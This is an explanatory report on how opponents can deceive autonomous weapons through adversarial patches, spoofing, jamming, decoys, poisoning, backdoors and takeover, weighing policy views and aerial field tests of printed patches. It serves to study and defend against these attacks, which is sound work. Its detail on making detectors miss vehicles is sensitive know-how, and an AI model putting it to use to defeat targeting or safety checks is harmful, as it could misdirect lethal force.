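# Adversarial attacks on the perception, targeting and control of autonomous weapons

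## How autonomous weapons find targets and how an opponent can interfere

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. It needs sensors, software that turns their signals into a picture of the surroundings, and a rule for acting on that picture. Most also need a way to determine their position, and many keep a radio link to the people who launched them. An opponent can try to interfere with each of these parts.

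Armies interfered with targeting long before computers could recognise objects, by hiding vehicles, building dummies and jamming radio signals. Machine learning has added new methods, because the software that recognises objects is now usually a trained model, a program with a very large number of internal settings that are adjusted until its answers fit a set of example images. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces work on deceiving trained models back to 1988. Interest grew quickly after 2013, when two research groups independently found an effective way to make such models mislabel their inputs.

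### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and remotely operated weapons

States have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and public debate often uses the American one. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines them as weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out, had "a human operator", but the change matters little because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. The definition also includes weapons whose operator can watch and call off an attack, as long as the weapon does not have to wait for permission. The Department calls these weapons operator-supervised.

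A remotely operated platform, by contrast, has a person actively controlling it from elsewhere. The first-person-view drones that both sides fly in Ukraine are a familiar example. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says it takes three to six people to hit one target with one such drone, including a pilot and a commander who decides whether to engage.

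Semi-autonomous weapons fall in between. They may track a target, time the shot and home in by themselves, but they engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. One example is a fire-and-forget missile that steers itself to a target chosen by a person. A group must be a particular one, such as a given formation of tanks, rather than any tank of a certain model. The usual public example of an autonomous weapon is Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to detect, attack and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a legal analysis from July 2026, describes even the Harpy as only "arguably" autonomous.

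A weapon's hardware does not determine whether it counts as autonomous. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone, but in 2023 Anduril's chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each target. Analysts read a 2021 United Nations report as evidence that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, which the drone's manufacturer disputes. CSIS calls Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous directly after stating that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy. Claims about what a particular weapon does alone therefore deserve some caution. The official wording may also change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but the January 2023 text was still the public version in early December.

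The distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons matters less for deception than it first seems, because both can use the same cameras and recognition software. They differ in whether a person chooses the target before the weapon uses force.

### One engagement, step by step

Consider a generic small aircraft with a camera, which its crew has sent to search a stretch of ground for armoured vehicles.

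An autonomous weapon starts with raw signals. A camera turns light into a grid of numbers, and a satellite-navigation receiver works out the weapon's position from faint radio transmissions. An opponent can block the camera's view, for instance with smoke, or jam a signal by drowning it out so that the receiver gets nothing useful. An opponent can also spoof a sensor or receiver by feeding it a false signal that it processes as genuine.

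Then a model marks the regions of the image that probably contain an object and gives each a confidence score. The software drops every region that scores below a set threshold. If an opponent can push a vehicle's score below that threshold, the vehicle drops off the weapon's list of detected objects even though it is in plain view. This would be an evasion attack, which is a change to what the sensors receive during use that causes a trained model to err. The best-known tool is the adversarial patch, a visible pattern computed to make an image model miss or misname an object. NIST explains that object detectors are harder to fool in this way than models that put one label on a whole picture, because the attack has to work in several candidate regions at different scales.

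Identification labels each detected object, for example as a tank, tractor or ambulance. An opponent may want a tank labelled as a tractor, or the reverse. Decoys, which are objects built to resemble a target, are also meant to cause misidentification. An opponent may also interfere with this step long before the flight by poisoning, which means corrupting the training data or the model so that the finished system misbehaves. A poisoned model can carry a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

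Tracking links the detections in successive images into one moving object with a position and a speed. Because a tracker uses many images, a single bad one often does no harm. An attacker has to sustain the error as distance, angle and light change, or break the link so that the track jumps to something else. Perception covers every step so far, from the raw signal to the list of objects, positions and identities.

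The weapon now compares that list with its orders to check for the right kind of target, inside the permitted area and time. The Department of Defense requires a weapon that cannot keep to such limits to break off the attack or ask the operator. A false position could make a forbidden place appear permitted, and jamming could stop the weapon from getting the operator's answer. Many machines also use a control policy, a rule that maps what the machine perceives to what it does. The machine often learns this rule by trial and error. An opponent may be able to cause such a policy to produce bad actions by behaving oddly, even when the machine's perception is accurate.

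At this step, the weapon can miss something it should attack, or it can use force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, which the Department calls an unintended engagement. Raising the confidence threshold reduces unintended engagements but increases missed targets. The Department asks for an acceptable level of unintended engagements from a weapon that still does its job, rather than the safest possible setting, under which the weapon would never fire. An opponent can try to cause either kind of error.

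The last stage is the attack itself. An opponent can still deceive the weapon during its final approach if it keeps using its sensors until it hits. Takeover means gaining command of the machine or its software, after which the opponent no longer needs to deceive the sensors.

Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, reviewed 237 papers, two thirds of them on computer vision in general and one third on autonomous systems such as driverless vehicles and robots. They argue that errors in perception usually spread to later stages. Each stage uses the output of the one before it, with little human oversight, so a wrong label can lead to a wrong plan and then a wrong movement. This is plausible for weapons as well, though later stages can also catch errors, for instance when a track is physically impossible or lies outside the permitted area. The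 review also found that most researchers test defences at the perception stage and do not measure the effects on later stages. Results from tests on an object detector alone therefore do not establish what would happen in an engagement.

### Telling the kinds of interference apart

These methods differ in whether and where they introduce something false. Jamming introduces nothing false; the receiver loses information, and the machine may well detect the loss. Spoofing sends a false signal. A decoy gives off a genuine signal but is not the object it resembles. In an evasion attack, the signal can be genuine and the object what it appears to be, yet the trained model still produces the wrong output. Poisoning corrupts the model before launch. A backdoor requires both corruption beforehand and a trigger during use, and NIST identifies it as the only kind of attack in the research literature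 that requires control over both training data and live inputs. In a takeover, the opponent gives the machine orders, so its picture of its surroundings may be accurate. NIST leaves attacks on the underlying computers and platforms to conventional cybersecurity.

It makes sense to call an inflatable tank a decoy, although it meets the literal definition of an evasion attack. It changes what the camera receives during use and makes a trained model err, but a soldier looking at the same picture would make the same mistake because the picture itself is misleading. More training on similar pictures will not help if they contain no clue that the tank is fake, whereas a different kind of sensor or a report from someone on the ground might. "Evasion" can then be kept for errors that depend on how the model processes its input. This usage fits NIST's account of image attacks, in which people still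 recognise the altered picture as what it was.

The boundary is still a matter of degree. If the model labels an object as a tank with high confidence but no attentive person would, the object counts as evasion. The comparison with a human observer is much less useful for radar or other signals that nobody reads by eye.

The other hard case is a drone that follows a false navigation signal and lands where the opponent wants it. This is spoofing rather than takeover, even though the opponent ends up with the aircraft, because the opponent did not command the drone before it landed. The drone's own software kept steering correctly towards its assigned destination, but it used a wrong estimate of the drone's position.

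An attacker who controls only the position estimate can change where the drone flies but cannot rewrite its target list or order it to fire. The attacker loses all influence once the receiver rejects the signal or the drone navigates by other means. Better protection of the command link would not have prevented the landing, because nobody broke into the link. Once the drone is on the ground, whoever holds it may be able to get into its software, which would be takeover in the proper sense.

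### Why a trained image model can react to changes that people ignore

People know that a tank is a heavy, solid vehicle with tracks, but an image model learns only from pictures and their labels. Training rewards the use of any pattern that separates the labels, even one a person would consider irrelevant, so the model may rely on fine texture or the background. Changing that pattern can change the model's answer, even though the tank looks the same to a person.

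Another part of the explanation is that many small changes add up. A very simple model might multiply every number in an image by a weight, sum the results, and label the image "tank" if the total is above zero. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Suppose every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and an attacker can change each number by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which a person would hardly see. If every change lowers the total by as much as possible, the total falls by 150,000 × 0.001 × 0.03 = 4.5. An image that scored 2 now scores −2.5, so the model no longer labels it "tank".

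Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect on this model, because it pushes the sum up about as often as down and mostly cancels out. The typical shift is around 0.012, nearly 400 times smaller than the shift from a deliberately chosen change. A model can therefore work well with a dirty lens and still fail when someone deliberately makes a change of the same size. Real networks are more complicated than a single sum, but they often behave somewhat like one over small changes. Researchers still disagree about how much of the sensitivity this explains.

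In the figures that Lopez Pellicer and colleagues compiled, attacks with that same limit of 0.03 succeeded 65 to 85 percent of the time when the attacker made one calculated step, and 90 to 99 percent when the attacker refined the change over several steps. Those attackers could compute directly how the model would respond and could edit the pixel values themselves, which few opponents on a battlefield could do. The one-step changes also carried over poorly to other models.

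### What the attacker knows, can touch and can spend

Researchers describe those advantages in a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, what they can access and what resources they have. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its structure and training data. Testers assume this, even if it is unlikely, to find out how bad the worst case is. A black-box attack assumes little or no such knowledge. The attacker may send inputs to the model and study the outputs, or may develop the change on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one. Gray-box attacks assume something in between. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it.

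NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the access that any ordinary user has. That reasoning fits an online service better than a weapon, since an opponent can seldom submit thousands of test pictures to a missile and read the scores. But designers cannot safely assume that a weapon's vision model will stay secret. Weapons fall into enemy hands, and Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe how builders of autonomous systems reuse general-purpose vision models and inherit their known weaknesses.

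What the attacker can alter matters at least as much. A digital attack alters data inside the machine or on its way there, while a physical attack alters the scene in front of the sensor. A physical attack has to work despite changing light, shifting camera angles, three-dimensional surfaces and a background that the attacker cannot edit. Most of the very high success rates in the literature come from digital attacks. This difference is important for a weapon in flight, because anyone who can rewrite the camera's pixels has already broken into the machine and may have better options than changing pixels. A physical attack requires no break-in, because the opponent already owns the vehicles that the weapon is looking for.

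So a claim such as "this detector resists adversarial patches" is ambiguous without a threat model. The opponent might have never seen the software and have an afternoon to prepare, or might have a captured copy and a year.

### Reliability and resistance

Reliability depends on the chance that a system errs on a scene drawn from normal use. Resistance, which matters when an opponent chooses the conditions, depends on the chance that *at least one* of the changes the threat model allows would make the system err on such a scene. If doing nothing is among the allowed changes, the second chance is never smaller than the first, and it can be much larger. The error rate in normal use doesn't reveal this weakness. For example, a model that errs on one scene in a hundred in normal use will be wrong nearly every time if an opponent can add an error-triggering feature to nearly every scene.

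Failures that an opponent causes also cluster, because an attack that works against one copy of the software will probably work against every other copy on the same day. Ordinary faults tend to be scattered, with one aircraft losing a sensor today and another misreading a shadow next week.

The Department of Defense uses "failure" for both accidental faults and enemy interference, listing human error and coding mistakes alongside jamming, spoofing and decoys. This may make sense to a commander who cares about the outcome. NIST leaves accidental flaws out of its classification of attacks. Separating the two is better when weighing evidence, because a long run of successful trials supports a claim that a weapon is reliable but may be very weak evidence that it can resist interference. An opponent can exploit this difference without any special technique. One who learns that a weapon performs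 badly in fog, and waits for fog, has chosen the conditions without altering the weapon or the scene.

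## The main views on whether autonomous weapons can be made resistant

People who argue about whether autonomous weapons are reliable enough often don't say whether they mean ordinary errors or errors caused by an opponent. Several of the best-known public statements deal only with ordinary errors, so readers have to infer what they imply about deception.

Opinion falls roughly into four groups. Some officials and legislators think engineering and rigorous testing can make the weapons resistant enough to use. Critics answer that nobody can yet trust learned perception against an opponent, so states should limit or ban the weapons. A more technical group thinks that computed attacks such as adversarial patches are hard to carry out in the field, and that camouflage, decoys and jamming matter more. Others would stop looking for a fixed level of resistance and instead compare the weapons with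 the people they replace and with the harm that delay could cause. The groups overlap. For example, someone can doubt that patches work in combat and still want a ban.

### Engineering and hard testing can make the weapons resistant enough

One view is that deception is another threat to a weapon, like jamming. Armies have jammed each other's radar since the Second World War, and they still use radar because engineers keep improving it and crews learn its limits. On this view, an autonomous weapon needs enough resistance to deception for its particular task, and testers can find out whether it has enough by trying to deceive it.

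Michael Horowitz, who helped update Directive 3000.09 at the Pentagon in 2022, is fairly relaxed about the revision that President Trump has ordered. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he said he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. It has an obvious reason to do so, since a weapon that misfires endangers the troops who launched it. But Horowitz was talking about reliability in general, not resistance to adversarial attacks in particular, and he also wants Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

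The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work "against adaptive adversaries", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also require a way to stop an attack, records of why the weapon chose a target, and a database of failures and near misses. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its members apparently think that such testing and supervision make wide use acceptable. However, the Pentagon's budget request would cut the test office's funding by two thirds.

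*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a National Academies report advising the US Air Force, suggests that engineers start with strong cyber defence, the first line of defence against many adversarial attacks, and probably most. Keeping intruders out would block most digital attacks at once. The report also acknowledges that Air Force testing cannot cover every potential cyber problem. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded both defences against deception, in its GARD programme, and authorised attackers, in its SABER programme.

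The view depends on these premises:

- Testers can find the important ways of deceiving a weapon before an enemy does.
- Defences keep working after the enemy learns about them.
- "Resistant enough" has a measurable meaning for each task, and commanders keep the weapon to the tasks it has passed.
- Testers have the money and independence to stop a weapon that fails.

### Learned perception cannot yet be trusted against an opponent

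In IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks argued that armies would send autonomous weapons to the places where they are easiest to deceive. Making a trained model err takes careful work, so one might hope that few people will try it in civilian life, but an army's opponent has the time, energy and ability to prepare attacks. Armies most want to use autonomous machines in contested or enemy-held areas, which are dangerous for soldiers largely because the enemy controls the surroundings. That control also makes the machines easier to deceive.

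Danks adds that people find these failures unintuitive, which makes it hard to predict when an attack will work or how the machine will respond. He recommends human involvement in decisions wherever possible, rather than a ban, because the same attacks rarely fool a person.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the laws of war, objects even to an autonomous weapon that works as designed. Once activated, the weapon strikes when its surroundings match a generalised target profile, so the user "cannot determine in advance who or what will be struck", or exactly when and where. The ICRC (2019) also pointed out that industry standards for factory robots, autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for predictability, human supervision and a safe way to switch off.

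This argument holds even without an opponent, but an opponent makes it stronger, because if the surroundings trigger the strike, anyone who can alter them has some influence over what the weapon hits.

The ICRC wants new binding rules that combine prohibitions with restrictions, and the first recommendation in ICRC (2022) concerns unpredictable autonomous weapons. It also objects on ethical grounds to replacing human decisions about life and death with sensors and software, an objection that better engineering would not resolve.

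Missy Cummings, a professor who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre, makes a narrower technical case in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025). She calls for a ban on using generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or plans, to control or guide any weapon, on board or remotely. The ban would last until researchers can model and predict hallucinations, which are outputs that sound right but are false. A low error rate would not be enough to lift it, because a commander can plan around errors only if they are predictable. The ban would not cover conventional object detectors, which many adversarial patches are designed to fool.

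Cummings partly agrees with the supporters of testing. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, she warns that relying on simulation alone could lead to "catastrophic oversights", and she calls for physical test ranges and standard protocols. The position paper *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and Its Applications* identifies poor reliability in unfamiliar environments as a risk. This risk is relevant to adversarial attacks because an enemy can often make an environment unfamiliar on purpose.

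The best-known recent statement of the reliability argument comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that today's most advanced AI systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that the necessary guardrails do not exist yet. A day later, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) cited danger to American troops and civilians as the reason for not allowing its models in such weapons.

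The company did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. Amodei called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital, thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical, and offered to do joint research on making AI more reliable. He used "fully autonomous" only for weapons that take people out of the loop entirely, which is narrower than the Pentagon's definition.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it had no wish to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. The Pentagon wanted the models for "all lawful purposes", but its public reply did not claim that they were reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that Emil Michael, an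 undersecretary, accused Amodei of wanting to control the military personally. Anthropic later answered that its exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that operational decisions belong to the military.

In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred it from military contracts. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the majority took seriously the Pentagon's reliability concern that overly constrained models might shut down and make an operation fail. In August a judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation as unlawful retaliation. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Morse thought the full court would probably grant one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.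 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Anthropic feared that a model would attack the wrong thing, and the Pentagon feared that the model would stop working when troops needed it. An enemy could try to cause either failure, but neither side discussed an enemy deceiving the model in its main public statements.

People who want limits or a ban because of deception rely on several premises:

- Opponents will have enough time, skill and control over the surroundings to find errors that they can exploit.
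- Nobody can predict those errors well enough to keep the weapon out of the conditions that cause them.
- Engineers will not close the gap soon. Cummings and Anthropic leave open that they might close it later.
- A wrong strike is serious enough that uncertainty should count against using the weapon.

### Computed attacks are hard to carry out, and older means matter more

The fullest public defence of this view is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic papers imply, because such attacks require a lot of knowledge and often cannot reach the sensor. Older techniques can be cheaper, more practical and more effective than these attacks.

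In their scenario, one side uses cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications to look for a valuable enemy asset, while the other side tries to stay hidden. Software screens the data, and people check what it finds.

In the camera tests, Zhang and colleagues had a drone film a vehicle driving through open country, with and without printed patches. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the three detection models. When they added the patches digitally, detection fell almost to zero in all three. The printed patches still disrupted detection at low altitude, but the effect disappeared above roughly 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. They estimated that a patch would need to be at least the size of a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances.

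By one calculation, even if an attack succeeded in 99 percent of video frames, a model processing 30 frames a second would still identify a vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, which might be enough to track it. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but neighbouring frames look almost the same, so the real gaps could be much longer.

In a simulation, a cheap physical countermeasure lowered a radar detector's score from 57 to 32 out of 100, and retraining the detector on examples of the countermeasure brought the score back to 56. An attack may therefore stop working soon after the defender notices it, but Zhang and colleagues admit that an attack meant to hide something is hard to notice.

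Their most direct comparison of old and new methods used voice recordings. A computed attack lowered a model's accuracy at naming the speaker from 82 to 70 percent. Two crude changes to the signal lowered it to 56 and 32 percent, though a third lowered it only to 75. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the computed attack, because its inventors had designed it for software that transcribes speech. The results also have little direct bearing on weapons that use cameras.

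One of the study's results weakens the claim about attackers' knowledge. A simple image classifier was right 73 percent of the time on normal pictures. Its accuracy fell to 8 percent when the attacker knew everything about it, and to 18 percent even when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data. However, the attacker could edit every pixel, and the researchers suspected that their small, uniform set of pictures had made it easy to build a good substitute model.

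The study has other limits. It left out decoys and attacks through computer networks, and it includes a warning that the risk could change. The camera result also depended largely on distance, which shrinks as a munition approaches its target.

Later writers have mostly shifted the focus from the model to the whole system around it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) treats the design of systems and working processes as an effective defence, even when the model itself is weak. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) repeats the warning that academic attacks may fail in real situations. It adds that ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical if the attacker can gain access.

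None of this makes autonomous weapons resistant. If a cheap decoy works as well as an expensive patch, the weapon's owner is worse off, because more opponents can afford the decoy. The view is mainly advice about which threats deserve attention, and its premises are:

- Opponents can seldom edit sensor data or obtain a good copy of the model.
- Changes in distance, angle and light will continue to spoil computed patterns.
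- Opponents will choose the cheapest method that works, and that will usually be an older one.
- Defenders will notice new attacks in time to respond.

### The right comparison is with human error and the cost of delay

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued against delay in a memorandum of 9 January 2026 setting out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Department of Defense. He describes military AI as a race that the faster side will win, and tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", a term he does not define. He also orders the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

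The memo includes test and evaluation in a list that begins with "blockers". The wording could mean that testing is an obstacle or that something is obstructing testing, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing is the obstacle. A board that meets monthly may waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Hegseth used a similar list in remarks reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient AI development*, and promised to blow up the barriers.

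The memo does not discuss enemies who deceive the department's models. The most relevant part is its aim of "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt". This approach has some support from the history of radar in the Second World War, from which Zhang and colleagues draw a similar lesson: it helped to recognise quickly that the enemy had defeated a device and replace it. But an update helps only if someone has noticed the attack, and a rushed update can introduce a new weakness.

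Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the strategy for measuring success by how fast the military adopts AI rather than by reliability or performance. The criticism is mostly fair, although the memo also calls for measures of "mission impact".

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS make a more careful case. They write that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is using autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. They therefore want the United States to start experimenting now in its own exercises, while evaluating the AI's performance and assessing its risks. Exercises can't fully replace a real enemy, but they could include people who try to deceive the weapon.

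Neither Hegseth's memo nor the CSIS paper compares the errors of autonomous weapons with those of people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long made that comparison, arguing that armed robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because a robot need not shoot first to protect itself. People do make terrible mistakes. According to NOTUS, the United States struck a girls' school early in the 2026 war with Iran after labelling it a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. But American forces were using AI to help identify targets in that war, so the strike does not show how people perform without it.

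Deception complicates comparisons between autonomous weapons and human crews, because some attacks fool a model but not a person. In a hypothetical example, a crew misidentifies 5 percent of targets and an autonomous weapon misidentifies 2 percent. An opponent has an attack that always fools the weapon and never fools the crew, and can use it in a share *p* of engagements. The weapon's error rate becomes 0.02(1 − *p*) + *p*, which exceeds the crew's 5 percent once *p* passes about 3 percent. Real attacks work less consistently, and decoys fool crews too. Still, a weapon can outperform people in peacetime trials and lose that advantage in war to an attack the enemy uses occasionally.

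The comparison favours using the weapons only under certain premises:

- Waiting has a real military cost, and rivals who field weapons early learn things that exercises cannot teach.
- The weapon makes no more errors than the people it replaces, including the errors that an opponent causes.
- Engineers can correct faults in use faster than opponents can exploit them.
- Early failures are not so grave that later improvement fails to make up for them.

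### The factual questions on which the views part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how to weigh a civilian death against a lost battle. The rest turns on questions that evidence could help to answer:

1. **Do attacks on image recognition work outside the laboratory?** Danks's argument assumes that opponents can manage it, while the RAND field test found an effect that faded with distance.
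2. **Does combining several sensors prevent deception?** The RAND researchers expect it to make attacks much harder. The benefit shrinks if one trick, or one fault in the software that combines the signals, can defeat several sensors together.
3. **Can an opponent exploit learned control policies?** Most of the public argument concerns recognising objects. If an opponent can mislead a machine just by behaving oddly, better recognition will not be enough.
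4. **Do defences hold against an attacker who adapts?** The case for engineering depends on this, and so does the hope of updating faster than the enemy.
5. **Can takeover through software, data or communications be ruled out?** If ordinary cyber attacks are the easier route, a weapon that resists every patch may still be insecure.
6. **What could testing show?** Supporters of testing need results that say something about attacks nobody has tried yet.
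7. **What do militaries require, and what do they do?** Horowitz's trust in the military is only as good as its actual practice, including how it funds its testers.
8. **Can human supervision or limits on use cover the remaining weakness?** Danks relies on people to notice when a machine has gone wrong, which they can do only if they have enough time and information. The answer also affects who bears legal responsibility when an opponent causes a wrongful strike.

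## Do attacks on image recognition work outside the laboratory?

Attacks on image recognition sometimes work outside the laboratory, under conditions that favour the attacker. Researchers have printed patterns that made a detector much less confident about real cars filmed from above, and another team has misled consumer drones in flight. A third team printed patches that had worked well on screen, but it found no frame in which they worked outdoors. The most striking figures for military vehicles come from edited video, and none of these experiments involved a weapon.

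### From edited pixels to printed patterns

The first attacks changed pixels in digital pictures. Kurakin and colleagues then printed altered pictures and photographed them with a phone, according to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, by Du, Chen and colleagues (2021). This weakened the effect, and Lu and colleagues found that it also faded at other distances and angles. Later researchers computed patterns to work across many simulated views instead of one picture. This led to stickers that made models misread stop signs and, in 2019, to cardboard patches that hid people from a detector. Such attacks carried over poorly to the next version of the same detector.

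Nearly all of this work took place at ground level and at short range. From the air, a vehicle covers few pixels, and haze, glare and height can blur a pattern. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, studied detection from the air for TNO, a Dutch research organisation, together with the Dutch defence ministry. But Du and colleagues point out that the study did not include aerial footage of printed patches.

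### Military vehicles on recorded video

TNO's later study, *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024), has the most relevant targets. It used a public collection of videos of seven military and two civilian vehicles, each driving in a circle at distances of 1,000 to 4,500 metres from the cameras. The researchers trained a detector on these videos, then computed one faint overlay and added it to every frame. They computed the overlay using only two vehicles, one military and one civilian, and tested it on the other seven.

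They measured the result with mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. The medians below are calculated from their figures for the seven vehicles.

| Video | Score without the overlay | Score with the overlay | Mean drop | Median drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 0.62 | 0.02 | 97% | 97% |
| Infrared, night | 0.63 | 0.08 | 87% | 89% |
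| Visible light, day | 0.70 | 0.19 | 75% | 78% |

The abstract reports a median drop above 95 percent, but this is true only of daytime infrared. It gives the same figure for a test that applied an overlay computed at one distance to seven others, but the results listed for those distances have a median of 90 percent. These effects are still very large, though some individual figures are less impressive than they look. The detector scored 0.11 on one vehicle before any attack, so a 100 percent drop there is a fall of only 0.11.

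In a control test, random noise of the same strength lowered the score by less than 1 percent on average, and a shuffled version of the overlay lowered it by 16 percent. The overlay's damage therefore came from the arrangement of its changes, not their size.

The attack's effect depended heavily on the sensor. When van Lier and colleagues applied an overlay made for one kind of video to another kind, the average drop was between 2 and 42 percent. The overlay made for visible light had almost no effect on infrared video.

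The attacker in this study needs full knowledge of the detector to compute the overlay, and access to the camera or its data stream to apply it. The researchers call this a worst case in which the system is already compromised, and they think layered security makes it unlikely in practice. They showed that an intruder could blind a detector. The altered picture may also look normal to an operator, but this finding is tentative because they judged visibility by eye and suspected that trained operators might notice. The study provides no evidence about what a vehicle's crew could achieve with paint or printed sheets.

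### Printed patches filmed from above

Two older field tests of printed patches against overhead object detection led to opposite conclusions. Du and colleagues thought the patches were a realistic threat. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, called their own patches "entirely ineffective".

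Du and colleagues tested adversarial patches using three cars, which they filmed from a building at a height of 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres. They knew everything about the detector, and they computed the patches from pictures of the same street and car park where they later tested them. They measured the detector's confidence that an object was present.

On the street, one layout of the patches worked about as well outdoors as on screen, lowering confidence by 66 to 80 percent outdoors and 71 percent on screen. The other layout lowered it by 81 percent on screen, but outdoors by only 57 percent on one car and 25 percent on another. In the car park, the reduction was 88 percent on screen and 25, 49 and 79 percent on the three cars outdoors. The study's text gives the range of outdoor reductions as 25 to 85 percent, but the largest in its results table is 80 percent.

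A patch can lower a detector's confidence in a car without hiding the car. One car scored 0.914 without a patch, and the researchers set the detection threshold at 0.5. A 25 percent drop would leave that car at about 0.69, still well above the threshold, while an 80 percent drop would take it to 0.18. Drops in the upper half of this range would therefore hide the car in many frames.

Another weakness is that Du and colleagues compared their patches with random patterns only on screen, not outdoors. The random patterns lowered confidence by 22 to 51 percent merely by covering or surrounding part of the car. The 51 percent drop came from the on-screen car park test, and two of the three real cars in the car park showed a smaller drop than that. It is therefore unclear whether the computed pattern contributed anything for those two cars. The street results are much stronger evidence.

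For a harder test, Hartnett and colleagues hired a drone photographer to film one vehicle driving around a desert property, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), in bright sun and clouds of dust. They recorded 22 video sequences, some with patches and some without, and ran the footage through four detectors. They had full knowledge of the detectors, and they also tried each patch on the ones it was not made for.

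On screen, the larger patches cut one detector's score from 0.45 to zero and another's from 0.71 to 0.02. Outdoors, the researchers "were unable to identify a single frame" in which a patch worked as intended. Close-up phone pictures of the printed patches still confused the models, which is evidence against the printing mistake the researchers had suspected. A patch added digitally to one of the desert images also worked. Most of the evidence suggests that viewing conditions, especially scale, caused the outdoor failure. In one on-screen example, shrinking the patch or the picture by about a tenth eliminated the effect.

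The same group's RAND feasibility study reported some disruption at low altitude, which doesn't quite match the total failure described here. Neither account is evidence that printed patches worked at the heights where most of the filming took place.

This negative result has weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Two of the four detectors were close to useless even without an attack, scoring 0.00 and 0.05 on ordinary test images. The researchers tried only one type of attack and did little to prepare it for changing views. They trained one patch to handle changes in size, but this made no noticeable difference. Their patches were also meant to produce many false detections and draw attention away from neighbouring objects, whereas those of Du and colleagues were meant to hide the car itself.

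The two studies are compatible given these differences. An attacker who knows the detector, the place and the approximate height can sometimes make a printed pattern work, but a small change in those conditions may make it fail. An opponent waiting for an autonomous weapon would know the place but might not know the height or direction of approach, and would probably not have the detector.

### What has followed since 2025

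*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports results on screen and in the field. The field results, including the number of frames, are those of Du and colleagues, who are credited in the table. The two papers do not independently confirm each other, because their field results come from the same tests on three cars.

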